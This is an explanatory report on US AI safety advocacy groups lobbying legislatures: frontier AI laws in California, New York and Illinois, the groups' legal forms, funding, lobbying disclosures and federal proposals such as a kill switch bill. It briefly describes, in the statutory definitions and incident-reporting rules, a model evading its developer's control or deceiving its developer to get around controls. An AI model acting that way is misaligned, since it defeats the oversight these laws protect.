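# Safety-focused advocacy organizations lobbying legislatures on frontier AI

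## Who are the safety groups, and how does a nonprofit lobby a legislature?

Safety-focused advocacy organizations (safety groups) are nonprofits whose main legislative aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). They draft bills, recruit legislators to introduce them, gather allies, negotiate amendments and press governors to sign. The best known in the United States are Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. A few counterparts work in London and Brussels. Safety groups focus on the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and on harms on the scale of mass casualties. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws of the kind these groups ask for, but Congress had not.

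### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk in law

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data and general uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text of California's law, SB 53. The law counts later training, such as fine-tuning, toward that total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

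A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at 50, like the others.

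Because the definition covers only harm from a "single incident," it excludes biased hiring software and chatbots that harm teenagers one at a time, even though either may do great damage in total.

Trade associations have criticized the thresholds for leaving out too much. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also cited the governor's expert working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. It's a fair technical point, though the groups were also asking for lower penalties and a 60-day period to correct violations. The legislature kept the revenue test but conceded in the law's findings that legislation on smaller developers may be needed later.

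### The groups and their neighbours

Safety groups limit whose money they accept, to set themselves apart from AI companies and the trade associations that represent companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities, and Encode takes none from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. The Center for AI Policy refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. These are the groups' own accounts of their policies, and donors may still have other interests, but the restrictions do separate the groups from an industry lobby.

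Consumer, child-safety, labor and civil rights groups often sign the same letters even though they want different things from a law. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that people with very different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. In return, partners want support for their own bills. Encode's general counsel reviews partners' child-safety bills for conflicts with free speech before the group agrees to back them.

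Safety groups can also find allies among AI companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, saying it would require all large developers to follow practices that Anthropic already followed. The bill also served Anthropic's commercial interest, because a company that already pays for such practices is at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to pay for them too.

The table lists the main groups. It refers to two US tax categories, 501(c)(3), which limits lobbying, and 501(c)(4), which does not. It also uses the term "superintelligence", which means AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks.

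| Group | Place | Founded | Legal form | Main demand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Washington, D.C. | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Federal rules that protect the public from AI harms | Active |
| Encode | Washington, D.C., and California | 2020 | US nonprofit | Safety plans, incident reports, third-party audits | Active |
| Center for AI Policy | Washington, D.C. | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Licensing of the most advanced systems | Closed in 2025 for lack of money |
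| Future of Life Institute | United States, with staff in Brussels | 2014 | 501(c)(3) | Prohibition of superintelligence until proven safe | Active |
| ControlAI | London | 2023 | UK nonprofit company | Prohibition of superintelligence | Active |

### What each legal form permits

Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from their taxes. In exchange, the charity must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges this from all the circumstances, including the time of unpaid volunteers, and a charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. Because no one can know in advance exactly how much lobbying is "substantial", a charity may instead choose a second test based only on spending.

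The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out that scale. A charity may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the $500,000 after that, and 5 percent of anything further, up to a ceiling of $1 million. So a charity with a $2 million budget for its mission may spend

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

on lobbying, or 12.5 percent. At $17 million it hits the ceiling, which is then just under 6 percent. It owes a 25 percent tax on any excess and can lose its exemption if it overspends heavily across four years. The scale suits a research institute that lobbies a little. It's a poor fit for an organization that exists to pass bills.

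The IRS confirms that a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may make lobbying its primary activity if the legislation relates to its purpose. It may also campaign in elections if campaigning is not its main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). But its donors generally get no tax deduction.

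The super PAC is another vehicle, used for elections. This political committee may raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, as the Federal Election Commission (FEC) set out in *AO 2010-11* (2010), and may spend without limit to elect or defeat candidates. It may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one. A super PAC does not lobby on bills, but influences legislation by affecting who wins office and what sitting legislators expect to happen at the next election.

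Disclosure rules vary with a group's legal form. Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress that give their names, their spending and the issues they lobbied on, while the states run their own registers. Charities report lobbying costs to the IRS on Form 990, the annual return of tax-exempt organizations, although WeConservePA's *Lobbying Rules and 501(c)(3) Organizations*, a guide for land-conservation charities, notes that charities with receipts under $50,000 file only a short electronic notice that omits these costs. Super PACs name their donors to the FEC, but a donor can itself be a nonprofit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* warns that the original source of the money may stay hidden. A 501(c)(4) need not publish its donors. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists a number of its funders, whereas the Center for AI Policy withheld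 the names of its main individual donors. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly what a group spent on lobbying, but often much less about who paid for it.

### The route of a bill

Work on a bill begins well before a legislature sees it. A group with lawyers and technical advisers can give a busy legislator a finished draft, and the Center for AI Policy wrote model legislation for this purpose. A draft has no formal status until a member introduces it, so the group must then find a member with the committee seat, interest and stamina to carry it. State Senator Scott Wiener took on that role for California's frontier AI bills.

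In Congress and most states, the "sponsor" of a bill is the legislator who introduces it. In California that legislator is the "author", and the sponsor is an outside organization that formally backs the bill and helps draft and negotiate it. The state records who the sponsors are, and the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* names Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project on a line marked "SOURCE". Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode, as a cosponsor, was "in the room" for many of the negotiations, which she thinks groups usually aren't in other states. She also said that many of the decisions were Wiener's. Sponsorship is therefore good evidence that a group took part, but it doesn't show which words the group put into the law.

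In committee, groups testify and send letters, and the committee's staff write an analysis summarizing the bill and the arguments about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), has 56 entries under support, including safety groups, unions, parents' organizations and Anthropic. Nine business and industry associations opposed the bill, either outright or unless amended. Letters like these show legislators how much support they could cite to defend a yes vote, but counting them is a crude way to measure effort. Encode appears three times under different names, and the list includes the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money that year. The committee's staff also caution that some organizations may not have updated their positions.

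Much of a bill's substance changes through amendments, which are mostly negotiated in private. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but its author dropped them to meet opponents' concerns. Revanur says that safety advocates kept a provision industry wanted removed, which covers models that a company uses internally and has not released. The committee's analysis supports her claim that the provision survived, though in a reduced form, since companies now send the state confidential summaries instead of making the public disclosures required by the earlier text. Her claim that advocates saved it is a participant's account.

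The bill then goes to the governor, or in Congress to the president, who can sign or veto it. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, its less strict successor, on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it, and signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those amendments repealed the original article and replaced it. A group that stops lobbying once both chambers have voted can therefore lose much of what it won. In Congress, few bills pass on their own, so groups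 often try to attach a provision to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that nearly always passes.

After a bill is signed, the work moves to agencies. New York gave rulemaking power to its Department of Financial Services, which must set up an office to run the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Revanur's main concern at this stage is whether these offices will have expert staff and enough money, and Encode lobbies on that too. Few journalists cover this stage, but a reporting law would accomplish very little if nobody competent read the reports.

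### The ladder of demands

The groups' demands range from disclosure to outright bans. The mildest is that developers publish safety plans. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The state sets no standard for what the plan must contain on each subject, but the company must follow its own plan or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

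New York's amended act gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", while California allows 15 days. Both require notice within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. How much the state learns depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model and the developer might not have to report it as a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

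Whistleblower protection is meant to help when a company's reports are not honest. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it. Late amendments removed contractors from the protection, so an outside tester who finds something alarming is not covered.

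Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to undergo an annual independent third-party audit. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The company then publishes the report with redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and with the plan it wrote for itself, not whether the model is safe, so even a careful auditor could pass a company with a weak plan.

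Illinois goes furthest of the three states, but liability would go further still by making a developer pay for harm. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose breach of the act caused death, injury or property damage, with penalties tied to the cost of training the model. The New York and Illinois acts allow fines for breaking their rules but give injured people no new right to sue.

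Under licensing, the government makes its decision before there is a product or any harm. The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024 would have required developers of the most advanced systems to obtain a federal permit. One provision of New York's act requires registration rather than a license. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement gives only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the state doesn't judge the model before accepting it.

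The strictest proposal is prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Unlike licensing, which lets a regulator decide case by case, the ban would stop every developer at once, regardless of its safety plan, so it would need enforcement well beyond any one state.

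## How much money and staff do the American groups have?

The US groups are small next to the companies they want to regulate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had eight employees and spent $2.6 million in 2024, according to tax return data on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. Nearly half of that money went to two former Senate aides and two lobbying firms. Encode listed ten staff on its website in July 2026. By comparison, Anthropic spent almost $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

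### ARI's budget

ARI's revenue grew from about $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, nearly all of it from donations. The 2024 figure includes $3.1 million in pledges and grants that donors had not yet paid by the end of the year, because nonprofits generally book a firm pledge as revenue when the donor makes it. Without that $3.1 million, ARI spent about $448,000 more than it took in. It ended the year with $265,000 in cash and savings, enough for about five weeks at its average rate of spending in 2024, so it depended on donors paying on time. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money.

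ARI spent $1.35 million on staff, $467,500 on outside lobbying firms, and $6,197 on advertising. By purpose, it spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying, $542,000 on policy research, $180,000 on communications and coalitions, and the remaining $508,000 on administration and fundraising.

ARI also has a sister organization, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which does AI policy research. The center took in $4.6 million in 2024 and spent $954,000, according to Siviq. ARI's return leaves out this spending, which is about a quarter of the pair's combined $3.5 million. Actual combined spending may be a little lower, because a payment between the two would count twice, and they do have financial dealings with each other. ARI owed the center $110,283 at the end of the year.

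These sums exclude the other US groups, which file their own returns: Encode, the Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit) and Secure AI Project (a cosponsor of SB 53). ARI's budget therefore doesn't indicate the size of the whole field.

### The donors

ARI's main known funder is the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Impala, a database for grant seekers, the fund has given ARI $16.8 million.

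The $16.8 million figure may be unreliable. It comes from a machine-written summary that calls it a "substantial portion" of annual revenue of $501,700, which is impossible. It is also nearly three times ARI's total revenue for 2023 and 2024, so if it is right, most of the money must belong to later years.

Critics charge that a few donors speak through many groups. The groups usually defend their independence by citing their refusal of corporate money, but a group can refuse it and still depend on one foundation, as ARI does if Impala's figure is even roughly right. The broader claim requires evidence that the same donors fund several groups, which is hard to get because some groups don't name their donors. Overlap in staff is easier to see. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and its senior policy counsel, Brian McGrail, both came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But people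 in a small field often move between its few employers, so this is weak evidence that anyone is coordinating the groups.

### The lobbyists and their former jobs

ARI's best-paid employee in 2024 was a lobbyist, Douglass Calidas, who received $463,054. He had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. Satya Thallam, who joined in May and received $268,711, had been chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee and a senior counselor at the White House budget office. Both earned more than the executive director, Eric Gastfriend. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, worked ten hours a week without pay.

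Siviq calculates that ARI's top salary was higher than the top salary at 94 percent of similar nonprofits. ARI told the IRS that an independent expert had compared its pay with that of its peers. ARI is paying for people who know how particular offices work and whose former colleagues will probably return their calls.

The outside firms add more of these connections, in both parties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a page in the news organization's database of lobbying filings, lists six people on one such engagement. Among them are:

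- Lisa Kountoupes, a former White House liaison to the House of Representatives;
- Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Manchin;
- David Peluso, a former chief of staff to two Republican House members, Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Gus Bilirakis;
- Adam Hechavarria, a former legislative director to two Republican senators, Todd Young and Kelly Ayotte.

Encode's registered lobbyists have less of this experience. Its co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, listed no former government posts in their lobbying report for the second quarter of 2025. (Gandhi once had a technical role at NASA, but the form asks only about congressional jobs and senior or political posts in the executive branch.) Among Encode's other staff, Calvin worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, and McGrail advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Seve Christian, who directs Encode's California policy,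 previously spent seven years in the state legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, which Encode cosponsored.

### A lobbying report, line by line

Quarterly disclosure reports are the main public record of federal lobbying. The table shows the report that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) filed for the third quarter of 2024, with line numbers from the standard form.

| Line | What the filer enters | ARI's entry |
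|---|---|---|
| 8 | Year and quarter | July 1 to September 30, 2024 |
| 13 | Lobbying expenses | $230,000 |
| 14 | Accounting method | A |
| 15 | General issue areas | Computer industry; science and technology; budget |
| 16 | Specific issues | "Responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies; AI in the 2025 appropriations bills for Commerce, Justice and State |
| 17 | Bodies lobbied | House and Senate |
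| 18 | Lobbyists and their former posts | Calidas and Thallam |
| 19 | Foreign entities with an interest | None |

The $230,000 is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Federal rules require an organization with its own lobbyists to include in its total what it pays outside firms. Those firms report the same money as income on line 12 of their own reports, so adding ARI's reports to those of its firms would count some money twice.

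ARI paid outside firms $467,500 for lobbying in 2024, or about $117,000 a quarter if it spread the payments evenly. That would leave about $113,000 of the $230,000 for Calidas, Thallam and overheads. At their 2024 rates of pay, the two would have cost more than $200,000 for the quarter, so ARI seems to have counted only part of their time as lobbying. This is normal, because federal rules cover only contacts with officials and the preparation for those contacts.

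Line 16 is often vague. ARI named no bill under two of its three issue areas. Under the third, it named the bills that fund the Commerce Department, which then housed the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested frontier models. ARI may have been lobbying on the institute's funding, but it did not name a program.

Encode (2025) gave much more detail in its report for the second quarter of 2025. It listed two provisions of the annual defense bill, one on a military research program for AI reliability and the other on weapons-of-mass-destruction risks in defense purchasing. It also listed the preemption provisions of H.R. 1, the year's large budget bill, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill on removing sexual images from the internet. The report does not show whether Encode supported or opposed preemption. Filers don't have to give their position or name the legislators they met.

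### Checking the $2.81 million figure

Legis1, a political news and data service, puts ARI's federal lobbying spending at $2.81 million since April 2024. If the count stops at the end of 2025, the average is about $401,000 a quarter, well above the $230,000 that ARI reported for the third quarter of 2024. The total could be right only if ARI's spending grew substantially after that quarter, which is plausible because ARI had $3.1 million in pledges coming in and hired more firms. Confirming the total would require all of ARI's quarterly reports for the period.

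Legis1's figures for individual firms are less reliable. It gives $600,000 for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 for Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 for Navigators Global. But ARI told the IRS that in 2024 alone it paid Navigators $240,000 and Kountoupes's firm $227,500, which add up to the $467,500 on the return's line for lobbying fees. Both figures for Navigators can be correct if the firm did at least $100,000 of work that federal disclosure rules don't count, in which case Legis1's list understates what ARI paid. The list also omits the law firm DLA Piper, which received $118,000 in 2024 as an "advocacy & policy consultant".

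Legis1 also made a mistake about ARI's newest lobbying firm. It reported that ARI hired Neil Hill Global Strategies on January 9, 2026, and that the firm's two lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones, had "no prior congressional experience". It concluded that ARI was betting on technical expertise instead of connections. The firm's *Lobbying Registration*, the form that a firm files when it takes on a client, lists an effective date of November 19, 2025, and shows that both lobbyists have long records in Congress. Hale was general counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell and staff director of the Senate Small Business Committee. Jones worked for Cantwell and the Senate Commerce Committee, and was chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission. Hale signed this form on March 11, 2026, so Legis1 may have relied on an earlier version that left out their former jobs. Either way, the registration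 contradicts Legis1's conclusion and shows that Neil Hill fits the pattern of ARI's earlier hires.

### What the totals leave out

The biggest gap in the federal figures is state lobbying. Encode reported $50,000 of federal lobbying for the second quarter of 2025, when SB 53 was before the California legislature. That total excludes its work on the bill and any lobbying in New York. Ranking the groups by federal spending would put Encode near the bottom, although it cosponsored SB 53, one of the country's most important frontier AI laws.

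Research, advertising and campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators also fall outside the federal definition of lobbying. For ARI, for example, three quarters at $230,000 each would come to $690,000, about half of the $1.36 million it assigned to advocacy and lobbying on its tax return for 2024. Election spending follows separate rules and can be far larger. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. That is nearly eight times ARI's total spending in 2024.

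Two organizations can also do the same work and report different amounts, because line 14 of the *Lobbying Report* (2026) form offers three accounting methods. Method A, which both ARI and Encode used, applies the federal lobbying law's definitions. Methods B and C use definitions from the tax code, which also count state lobbying and appeals to the general public. An organization that uses B or C may therefore appear to spend more on federal lobbying than it does.

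Total budgets are also misleading because ARI could legally spend its whole budget on lobbying, while the Future of Life Institute, as a charity, could not.

### Compared with the companies

The table sets the two groups' quarterly reports beside those of two AI companies.

| Organization | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | April–June 2025 | $50,000 |
| ARI | July–September 2024 | $230,000 |
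| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million |

The figures come from different quarters, which exaggerates the gap because company lobbying has grown quickly. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that both companies' figures for 2026 were records and that their combined spending had roughly doubled in a year. That implies the two companies spent about $1.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, some thirty times what Encode reported for that quarter.

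The wider technology industry spends far more. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the campaign-finance reform group Issue One, reports $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 large companies and their trade associations. The text gives the period as January through June, which matches the daily average in the title, although the subheading gives it as April through June. At that rate, the industry spends as much on federal lobbying in about eleven days as ARI spent on all its work in 2024.

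The companies spending this money sometimes side with the safety groups, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53. They also lobby on many subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk. One *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026, filed from a San Francisco address that appears to be Anthropic's, names seven lobbyists and covers export controls, energy, health care, military purchasing and jobs, among other subjects. The company totals therefore overstate how much is spent opposing the groups on any one safety bill.

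AI companies and their allies can send far more lobbyists to Congress. *Generative Influence*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Encode had two registered lobbyists that year. The Public Citizen count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, so the number who work on it full time must be much smaller.

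## How do Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies work on Congress?

ARI had only two registered lobbyists on staff in 2024, so it has had to rely on the influence of others. It recruits companies, state legislators and other nonprofits to sign its letters, gives testimony and endorsements to members of Congress who want them, and sometimes advertises in a member's home state. It asks for binding federal safety standards, while the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI want a prohibition of superintelligence. ARI has gained supporters in both parties much more easily than it has changed federal law.

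### Why the founders went broad

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023 and launched it publicly on March 6, 2024. Carson, a Democrat, had represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for two terms, lost a Senate race in 2004 and later served as undersecretary of the Army. In that job he came to think AI would revolutionize warfare, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), and the arrival of ChatGPT persuaded him to build a team outside Silicon Valley to advise Congress on AI's civilian effects. Gastfriend had founded a health technology company and is an effective altruist, part of a movement that uses research to work out how to do the most good. The two provided the seed money. Carson was then president of the University of Tulsa and moved to ARI full time only in May 2025, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over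 AI* (2026).

*Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) lists three subjects for the group's work: current harms such as algorithmic bias and election interference, national security, and emerging risks that might grow unpredictably as AI improves. Carson later told Roll Call that he sees present harms and loss of control as connected. He argued that harm to children, discrimination and students' overreliance on chatbots weaken democracy and people's ability to think clearly, and that weakened institutions will cope badly with "misaligned" AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

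That may be right, but it's hard to test, and there's a simpler political reason to work on many issues. Far more legislators worry about children's chatbots, China or electricity bills than about AI escaping human control, so a group that works on all of these has a reason to visit almost any office. In September and October 2026 alone, ARI endorsed bills on humanlike chatbots for children, secrecy in data center contracts and research into testing AI, according to its own list of *Statements*.

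The founders wanted support from both parties. Carson told Axios that Republicans and libertarians on the group's board would help show that its approach had broad support. According to Audible's podcast summary *Brad Carson*, he has also argued that the public disliked AI from the start, unlike electricity or the car, which gives skeptics in both parties something to agree on.

ARI's first proposals borrowed from industries that Congress already regulates. It suggested an oversight board for AI auditors, like the one for accounting firms, and suggested that cloud computing companies check their customers as banks do. It also proposed a group of democracies to coordinate AI supply chains, modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. ARI meant these proposals to answer Silicon Valley's complaint that Washington doesn't know how to regulate AI.

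### Three letters for the AI Safety Institute

In 2024 ARI concentrated on asking Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and establish it in law, a request that much of the industry could accept. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and no act of Congress guaranteed its existence, so a new administration could reshape or close it.

ARI first lobbied on the budget, joining a software trade association, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and another nonprofit in April to ask Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. The request had more than 80 signers, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). In July ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wrote to committee leaders asking them to authorize the AI Safety Institute in law. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups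 Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) reports more than 45 signers. The two groups repeated the request in October, this time asking Congress to act by the end of the year, and had more than 60 signers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

The October letter, which the Information Technology Industry Council (2024) signed first, appealed to competition. The signers warned that without a strong institute, the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules". A consulting firm such as Accenture could sign that without taking a view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

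Congress did not act by the deadline. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), a draft proposal, reports that none of the more than 150 AI bills introduced in that Congress became law, citing the Brennan Center for Justice's bill tracker. The count may miss AI provisions inside larger bills. Signing required almost nothing of the companies, and their lobbyists could still work on other things.

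### Testimony on who pays for harm

On March 18, 2026, Carson testified before the Senate Commerce Committee about Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He asked the committee to support a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, that would make clear that the law's protection doesn't cover generative AI.

Section 230 protects a company only for content that someone else provides. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), Carson argued that a chatbot's answer doesn't qualify, because the company chose the training data, adjusted the model and set the terms on which it runs. He still wanted Congress to say so, because he feared that judges would extend the immunity to AI before Congress had considered the matter. His concern came from *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which a federal appeals court read Section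 230 as abolishing, for websites, the rule that a distributor could be liable if it knew about harmful content and did nothing. Later courts extended the immunity further.

Carson also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal framework. He said the framework could include compulsory liability insurance and "safe harbors", legal protection for companies that submit to outside review. Five months later, ARI ruled out safe harbors in its proposal. Carson may have been offering the Republican-led committee something that companies would like, or ARI may have changed its position. The difference matters a lot to developers because protection from lawsuits is one of the few things they stand to gain from an audit.

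That same month, by contrast, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws and avoid "open-ended" liability for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the floor.

### Pressure on Lori Trahan

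ARI took a more combative approach with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. She was working with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. Days before the draft's release in June 2026, ARI began running ads in Massachusetts that urged her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI and its partners, including Encode and Public Citizen, also gathered thousands of petitions from the state's voters, according to ARI's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

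On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states sent Congress a letter opposing the provision. The Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) names Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, as leading the effort in collaboration with ARI. But The Hill, in an article that ARI lists on its page *In the News*, reported that ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, organized it. ARI took part by both accounts, and a legislator's office has little reason to claim outside help it didn't have.

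Trahan and Obernolte split the draft into 11 bills and kept the override provision, which was still part of the package in September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Others shared ARI's objection. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because of the override. The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the override, but first praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI's harder line could alienate Trahan. Few members of Congress have put as much work into frontier AI safety, and ARI will probably need her vote on future legislation.

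### ARI's own plan

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, sets out the rules ARI would accept. They would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The state laws use a revenue test instead. A spending test would cover a rich startup that has nothing to sell yet, but it would miss a developer that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

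Each developer would publish a safety plan covering five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- cyberattacks;
- AI that automates AI research;
- large-scale manipulation;
- loss of control.

So far this resembles California's law. The main addition is that a federal regulator would decide what counts as an adequate plan and raise that standard over time. The level of protection could never fall, even if better safety science allowed simpler technical rules.

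Government examiners would continuously test the models and inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI thinks no healthy market for private audits exists today. Once there are enough competent private auditors, they could take over part of the checking, but only of whether a company follows its safety plan. The government alone would judge whether the plan meets the federal standard.

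Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their research AI does, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that a person checks. They would report any major change within four business days. ARI wants these reports because AI that speeds up AI research could make any standard outdated before the next review.

ARI would let senior officials halt training or withdraw a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would also require a company to stop work during any dispute with the regulator over whether a safeguard is adequate. This comes close to licensing, because a regulator with doubts could hold up a developer's work, even though the developer wouldn't need permission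 to begin.

States could still pass stricter laws, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The plan depends heavily on the government hiring people who understand frontier models as well as the companies do. ARI asks for special funding and hiring powers but doesn't estimate the cost or the number of examiners.

ARI also lobbies for controls on chip exports. In 2025 it backed the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to countries of concern. That October, according to its posts, ARI sent the Trump administration a memo opposing the sale of advanced Blackwell chips to China.

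### Stricter rules or a ban

ARI's plan does not include a ban on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both want. PauseAI US, a grassroots group that organizes protests and meetings with legislators, campaigns for an international pause in the training of the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's work has been closer to ARI's, and its parent organization helped lead the 2024 letter on NIST's budget.

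The groups still support some of the same bills. ARI, ControlAI, the AI Policy Network (a Washington lobbying group) and the Alliance for Secure AI all back the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to ARI's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Carson is quoted in the sponsors' announcement. The bill was still pending in mid-September.

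A group that wants a ban loses nothing by supporting an off switch in the meantime, but the groups disagree about what should happen before anything goes wrong.

| Proposal | Supporters | What would stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | ARI, ControlAI, AI Policy Network, Alliance for Secure AI | A government order after a serious incident |
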